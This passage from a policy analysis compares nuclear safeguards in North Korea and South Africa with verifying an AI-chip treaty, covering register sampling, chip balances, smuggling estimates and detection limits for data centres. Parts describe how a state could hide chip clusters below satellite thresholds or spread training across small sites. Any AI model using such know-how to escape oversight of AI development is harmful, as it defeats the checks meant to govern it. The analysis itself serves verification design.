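In May 1992, North Korea submitted an initial report declaring about 90 grams of separated plutonium, far too little for a bomb. The government said technicians at the Yongbyon nuclear centre had extracted it from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Weighing the plutonium would have shown only that the declared amount existed.

Inspectors also took samples of the plutonium and waste, and wiped surfaces in the laboratory. Plutonium contains the isotope plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays within a year of separation and about 14% within three years, so the ratio of the two isotopes shows when the plutonium was separated. The Yongbyon samples pointed to at least three separations over several years. The plutonium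 in the waste also did not match the declared product, although the two should have matched if they came from the same operation.

These results proved the declared history false but did not show how much plutonium was missing, because several small experiments might have left the same dates as several large operations. Inspectors needed to examine more waste, and American satellite photographs showed two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden some. In February 1993, Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March, less than two weeks before de Klerk's speech, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

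North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, but IAEA inspectors did not get the access they wanted. In 1994 operators removed the fuel from the Yongbyon reactor without keeping track of where each rod had been in the core. Measurements of selected rods could have shown how long they had been in the reactor, and therefore whether North Korea had secretly replaced an earlier load. Mixing up the rods destroyed this evidence, which would have been harder to forge than paper records.

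The IAEA had found that North Korea's declaration was false but could not force the country to account for its past plutonium production. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a book on the agency's role in four disarmament cases, notes that a refusal of access gave inspectors a reason to negotiate, and names North Korea as the main example. Later in 1994, the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the plutonium programme. The agency monitored the freeze while the question of past production stayed open.

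### What made the difference

South Africa's success was partly luck. Safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years, but the corporation had kept many from the mid-1970s. If it had kept only the required five years, inspectors in 1991 would have had no daily logs for most of the period since 1978, when the plant began producing highly enriched uranium.

Physical traces showed that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, but they contributed little in South Africa. Kelley recalls only one unexpected find there: the team detected highly enriched uranium at a firing site and traced it to contamination from a shared workshop. Measurements of stored tails and waste were more useful, though hard to make. Former inspectors describe thousands of waste drums on a hill full of snakes, where taking a random sample might mean reaching the last drum in the last row.

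South Africa also promised access "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason". The IAEA used that promise to visit places it had no ordinary right to enter. But the government would not name the foreign suppliers of uranium it had imported outside safeguards, so inspectors never saw the shipping papers. They had to check those imports against South African records and samples, without the sellers' records.

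Cooperation probably mattered more than any single technique. South Africa had already given up its bombs and wanted other countries to believe it, so it benefited from providing documents. A government that is hiding a reserve has the opposite incentive. South Africa is therefore good evidence that an honest state can support its declaration. It is weaker evidence that the same methods would catch a determined cheat, though they did catch a careless one in North Korea.

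### The Additional Protocol

In 1995 the IAEA cited all three cases as reasons to improve its ability to detect secret nuclear activities. This led to the model Additional Protocol of 1997, which is voluntary. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of certain equipment. They must also describe every building on a nuclear site, which would have included the unvisited buildings at Tuwaitha.

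The protocol lets inspectors enter places beyond the usual checkpoints and take environmental samples. Access normally requires 24 hours' notice, and sometimes only two hours. These rights give inspectors some of the access that South Africa granted voluntarily, but they are not a general right to search a country. Inspectors can ask to take samples at a specific place outside the declared locations, and a state that cannot provide access must try to satisfy them at a nearby location or by other means.

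The protocol cannot recreate missing records, and a state can refuse to sign it, as North Korea has. Even with the protocol in place, confirming that a declaration is complete can still take years. South Africa accepted it in 2002, and the IAEA first formally concluded that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for in 2010, almost 19 years after the initial report.

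## Applying the checks to chips: large numbers, interchangeable units and hidden stock

No inspectorate could look at every AI chip in the way that START's inspectors counted missiles, but inspectors can test a very long register by checking a random sample, provided that a serious violation would involve a large number of chips.

### How many chips inspectors would have to examine

Inspectors would pick unique identifiers at random from a facility's entries in the register, ask the operator to show them those chips, and check that each one is present and unaltered. Baker, adapting a proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, gives a formula for the number of chips they would have to examine each year:

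F · log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

N is the number of chips in the register. M is the number that someone would have to remove or alter to commit a serious violation, p is the probability of detecting it that inspectors want to achieve, and F is the number of inspection rounds per year. A chip drawn at random is one of the M with probability M/N, so a sample of n chips misses all of them with probability (1 − M/N)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives the sample size for one round. Baker assumes inspectors might draw the same chip twice, which slightly overstates the number they need.

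Baker applied the formula to a hypothetical world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than exist now, in which a violation requires between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year if 100,000 were missing and 580,000 if 10,000 were missing. The present stock is 20.2 million H100-equivalents. If each is treated as one chip, the same calculation gives much smaller samples for violations of that size.

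| Chips missing or altered | Chips to examine for 90% detection | Share of the register |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 460 | 0.002% |
| 10,000 | about 4,650 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | about 46,500 | 0.2% |
| 16 | about 2.9 million | 14% |

A large stock alone therefore does not make sampling impractical. If the stock doubled, the sample would double too, but inspectors would still examine the same small share of chips. Sampling becomes impractical when inspectors must detect a small number of missing chips. The model agreement requires registration above 16 H100-equivalents, and a search for 16 missing chips would mean examining about one chip in seven.

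Inspectors could set the registration threshold for clusters at 16 chips and still sample for larger losses, because 16 H100s would need two years to complete a prohibited run. The right value of M depends on which training runs an agreement prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals that limit training runs and found limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak 8-bit rate would pass 10²⁴ operations in about a day but would need three years to reach 10²⁷.

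Catching fast violations also requires more rounds. A hundred thousand H100s would take 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. To catch such a run before it finished, inspectors would need about 30 rounds a year, or 14,000 examinations, which is still manageable. They would also need a larger sample if they sometimes failed to recognise an altered chip. If they missed half of the altered chips they examined, they would need to examine about twice as many chips.

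Baker compared this burden with the IAEA's. The agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, checked 25,000 seals and, by Baker's estimate, examined another 140,000 items. The upper figure for 2.5 billion chips is only about three and a half times that.

To estimate disruption, Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. If a violation involved 10,000 chips, the interruptions would reduce world output by 0.006%, even if AI chips produced all of it. The corresponding loss from nuclear inspections is about 0.002%. Baker warns that these are extremely rough approximations. On the same assumption, a search for 16 missing chips would reduce the stock's computing time by about 4%.

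### Chips that were never on the list

Sampling the register cannot reveal a chip that nobody entered in it. Inspectors could also count the chips in a declared server room and look up some of their identifiers in the register. That would expose unregistered chips in the buildings they visit, but not elsewhere.

Baker describes at least five layers of detection against a secret stock. At least two would catch chips on their way to an undeclared site, at least two would catch them in storage or use there, and another relies on informants. Baker's argument that these layers cover every route assumes that the starting list is complete, but chips sold before the treaty may be missing from it.

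The gap weakens the strongest part of Baker's scheme. Baker estimates that instruments and checks at chip factories, sampling of registered chips, and a waiting period before owners scrap old ones would together have at least a 90% chance of catching a violation. None of these measures would detect a chip missing from the first register.

Nuclear inspectors have relied heavily on outside help with this problem. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Its ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. It learned of the facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers from the UN Security Council.

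### The chip balance

A material balance offers a way to estimate how many chips are missing from the declarations without knowing where they are. For the whole world it would be:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − unsold stock − chips scrapped or lost − chips declared

For a single country, inspectors would use domestic production plus imports, minus exports, in place of world production. Makers' and distributors' sales records would then connect the chips to their first buyers. Production should be the easiest figure to establish because there are few factories. Inspectors could check the chipmakers' figures against the amount of high-bandwidth memory that the three suppliers delivered, much as the IAEA compared South Africa's uranium accounts with its electricity records.

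Scrapped chips are probably the hardest entry to verify. Their owners have had little reason to keep proof of disposal, just as South Africa's operators had little reason to measure their enrichment tails. A claim that 5,000 chips went to a recycler in 2023 may be true but impossible to confirm. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips to certify their destruction, but this would help only with chips that still exist.

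A small percentage error in this balance means a large number of chips. One per cent of 20.2 million is about 200,000, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000. Current public estimates are not accurate to 1%. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction that removed around a million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the total. Epoch AI had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice by failing to subtract them from the category for other owners. Companies' own books would be better, but inspectors combining the books of many companies could easily double-count chips too.

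Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI has not linked to a named company, leaving about a million untraced. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because the untraced chips could be spread over thousands of owners with nothing to hide.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, provides a small real-world example of a balance of chips imported against chips counted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a difference of about 50,000. These figures don't show where the other chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

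Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal similar gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such a comparison would show inspectors which trade route to investigate, but they would still need invoices and serial numbers to convert the dollar gap into a number of chips.

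### How well anyone can estimate smuggling

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 were diverted or went missing. Adjusting for false reports and undetected cases raises this to about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. It gives about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

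Smuggled chips must leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so the two estimates should agree, and they roughly do. Their ranges remain wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, and the evidence does not narrow that range.

Other estimates are similar. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

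ChinaTalk started from CNAS's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI based much of its resale estimate on CNAS's method, so the agreement between these figures is weaker confirmation than it looks. Still, even the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 290,000, is larger than a 1% error in the world total.

### Which sites inspectors can find

If the balance shows that chips are missing, inspectors have to look for them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody were trying to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a researcher's method for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

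The cooling equipment of a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of an ordinary commercial building, and a data centre with 100 has no distinctive features visible from outside. Electricity records are also less useful at these sizes. A 2023 study estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for an inspectorate that carries out as many inspections as the IAEA to visit each one twice a year. The same study estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power that 100 H100s need.

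Deliberate concealment makes these limits worse. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that inspectors could not fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They call detecting hidden capacity the part of the problem "that determines whether verification succeeds", because without it inspectors would monitor only what owners chose to show them. If every new chip entered the register, inspectors would have to solve this problem only once, when the agreement began.

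Their claim is persuasive for agreements with low limits. Under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, finding a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would be much less urgent, because the cluster would need three years to exceed it. The figure of 10,000 is also uncertain because it rests, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, on a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

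Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they rely less on overhead imagery. They would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, server assemblers and distributors. They argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. They rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every size down to 16 H100-equivalents, and inspections as very useful down to 100. Their rating for satellites falls to "somewhat useful" at 1,000.

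These ratings are untested judgements and may be generous for small clusters. For domestic authorities, Scher and colleagues rate sales records as only somewhat useful at 100 H100-equivalents and below. A sales record identifies a buyer, who may since have resold the chips. Scher and colleagues' timetable also suggests that small clusters would be slow to find. Governments would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day but would need until the second year for those below 100, although Article V gives states 120 days to find everything.

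Under the model agreement, a state must admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours, and other parties may watch the site in the meantime. But each inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block a visit to its own territory, which is a serious political weakness. The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in each state, so inspectors would need good leads from sales records or informants before using one.

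### Tracking chips instead of buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that inspectors will miss some data centres and argue for tracking the chips themselves. Their main reason is distributed training, in which computers at separate sites work on one model. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each might do a training run that would otherwise need one site with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each smaller site "if they have the chips to begin with".

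They also point out that more than 80% of data-centre power goes to uses other than AI. Inspecting all large data centres would waste effort and might expose sensitive government networks, whereas a chip register would focus on the equipment the agreement restricts.

Scher and Thiergart's remaining argument, that authorities could monitor the supply at fewer than 20 factories, applies mainly to future chips. A state may already have the chips it would need for a hidden site. They also recommend monitoring data-centre construction. For a first count, inspectors would probably need both approaches, using sales records to estimate how many chips are missing and searching buildings to find them.

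### In what sense chips are interchangeable

Uranium is at least as fungible as chips, although people often talk as if fungibility set chips apart from nuclear material. One kilogram of uranium at a given enrichment can replace any other, and a plant can mix batches together. Inspectors have to measure it in bulk, and in South Africa the uncertainty in those measurements was large enough to hide several bombs' worth of uranium.

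Chips are easier to account for in this respect. They come in whole units, so a careful count avoids the kind of measurement error found with tails, and each can carry a serial number. If inspectors find an unregistered chip, they may be able to use its number to find the maker's records and the first buyer. Most errors in a chip balance will come from missing or false paperwork, which investigators can sometimes correct by finding another copy.

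Chips are harder to control because owners can resell them and a developer can combine several models in one project. A rule based on computing power therefore has to cover many products, and inspectors should sample the more powerful ones more heavily. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might eventually pool consumer graphics cards too, but expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice a large effort.

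Chips can also serve a user in another country without moving. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad, which American export rules generally allow. Uranium, by contrast, has to reach a bomb-maker physically, so its location is a good guide to who can use it. A chip register would need to record customers as well as addresses. Otherwise, a state could correctly declare every chip on its territory while relying on computing power that another state has declared.

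### Whether time corrects the first count

Highly enriched uranium lasts for millions of years, so a stock missing from a first declaration stays dangerous. A hidden stock of chips loses importance much faster. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year. If the whole stock grew at that rate, 200,000 hidden H100-equivalents would fall from 1% of the world total to about 0.16% in two years.

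Better algorithms, by contrast, make hidden chips more useful over time. If they keep cutting the computation needed for a given task threefold a year, the same 200,000 chips could do after two years what would take 1.8 million today. The hidden chips' falling share would matter most if the danger came from having the world's most capable model, because owners of more chips could use the same algorithms on a larger scale. If the danger began at a fixed level of capability, the hidden stock would become more dangerous every year even as its share shrank.

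An agreement that capped chip production would slow the growth that makes an old stock less important. Capping production without restricting algorithm research would therefore be the worst combination for inspectors who had started with an incomplete count.

Recent evidence makes algorithmic progress more worrying. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. At half their peak rate, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under four months, and the 200,000 chips that a 1% error would miss could do so in six days.

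*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more computing power. The owner of a hidden cluster would also need algorithms as good as Anthropic's, and enough computing power for the experiments that precede a final training run. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

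Anthropic has recommended that domestic rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If a treaty prohibited unapproved training runs above 10²⁵ operations, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the rule in about four months, and satellites already can't reliably find data centres that small.
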